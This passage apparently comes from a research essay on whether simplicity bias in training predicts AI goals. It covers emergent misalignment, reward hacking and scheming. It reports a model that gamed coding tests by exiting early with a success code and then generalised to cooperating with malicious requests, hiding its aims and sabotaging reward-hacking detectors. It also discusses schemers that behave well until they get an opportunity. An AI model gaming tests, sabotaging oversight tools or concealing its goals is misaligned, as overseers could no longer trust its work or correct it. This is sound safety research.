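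Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in a narrow fine-tuning task to look for better solutions. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while keeping the model better aligned on other questions. This is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to reach, although they searched on only one task. They also found that the model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the spread of misbehaviour depends partly on what the model has already learned.

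The general disposition may not be stable under further training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further fine-tuning could still repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. A solution that withstands small random disturbances can still change when further training favours different behaviour.

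### When reward hacking spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to broad misbehaviour too. They told a model about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that were open to those exploits. One exploit made the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail.

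The model learned to use the exploits, and it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to reason about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, although the training had not rewarded sabotage. The researchers chose tasks they knew were exploitable and taught the model how to exploit them, so their results show that learning to exploit tasks can lead to other misbehaviour but don't establish how common this is.

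How far the misbehaviour spread beyond the exploits depended on what the model had been told about them. In some runs, the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower. The available exploits were equally simple with either prompt, so their simplicity cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that hacking against the designer's wishes fits a general disposition to break rules, while hacking with permission also fits a disposition to do what the prompt allows. Both dispositions could have short descriptions for a model that has read a great deal about people who break rules and people who follow instructions.

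### From functions to goals

The same behaviour can fit many goals, so a bias towards simple functions need not be a bias towards simple goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light both press it as often as they can, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour which goal the agent has.

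Langosco and colleagues give a formula that makes the difficulty exact. Write τ for the observed behaviour and R for a possible goal. The probability of the goal given the behaviour is

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent with that goal would behave in this way, and η(R) is the goal's probability before anyone observes the behaviour. For the button and the lamp, p(τ | R) is the same. If the lamp goal was three times as likely at the start, it is still three times as likely after a million button presses. Evidence about which functions networks learn does not supply η(R).

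A bias over functions can still predict behaviour in new situations, because functions that agree in training may differ elsewhere. If "goal" is only a label for a pattern of behaviour, as Belrose and Pope hold, then predicting behaviour is enough to predict goals. An argument about a goal that the system hides needs more, because it depends on something in the system beyond its behaviour.

A simple goal can lead to complex-looking behaviour. "Win at chess" is a short goal, and a program that searches through possible moves can be short too, yet a compression algorithm would find almost no pattern in a long table of the program's moves. The simplicity-bias bound does not cover maps with many outputs of this kind. A planner's behaviour would therefore count as complex in measurements of compressibility or frequency even if its goal were short, so these measurements are no evidence that training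 favours planners with short goals. Simple behaviour, such as standing still, could also serve an elaborate plan.

The inference from many exploits to one goal is more plausible. "Seek whatever is rewarded" covers the intended behaviour where the reward is accurate and exploits where it is not. Like the general coding exploits described earlier, it replaces many separate tricks with one habit, but it still competes with honest work. Suppose a model can pass 5% of its training tasks only by an exploit, and that "do the task" takes 30 bits while "find out what the grader rewards and do that" takes 45.

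Honest work passes 95% of the tasks, while the reward-seeking policy passes all of them. In the weighting model, the reward-seeking policy gets more weight than honest work only when β is above about 210. If the designer removes the faulty tasks, both policies pass every task, and honest work has 2¹⁵ times as much weight at any β. The policy lengths used here are invented, and reward-seeking might be shorter than honest work in a model that already does a lot of reasoning about graders.

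Current evidence does not show whether frontier models have acquired the goal of seeking reward. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, as a reward-seeking model would. But an agent that cared about completing its assigned task could also have wanted this if it expected the scorer to reject a crude cheat. To tell these two goals apart, an experimenter would need tasks in which the agent knows that the scorer will reward one result and the user wants another.

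Simplicity bias gives little help in predicting whether training will produce schemers. A schemer behaves well until it has a good opportunity to stop, and the experiments on narrow misalignment suggest that such exceptions can be hard to learn. But a schemer that can plan would not have to store the exception, because it could work out from its long-term goal when to behave well. The simplicity of that goal matters only if models keep goals separate from their other habits and training gives each saved bit a large weight, and nobody has established either condition.

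The inference that carries over best is that when two goals earn the same reward in training, the learner's bias can determine which one guides its behaviour in a new setting. That goal may not be the one the designer would call simpler. Varied training can distinguish between the goals, sometimes with only a few examples. For language models, there is also reasonable evidence that a broad disposition can be easier to learn than a narrow exception. A designer who finds one exploit in training should therefore also test the model on unrelated tasks, because removing that exploit from the reward may not remove what the model learned from it.
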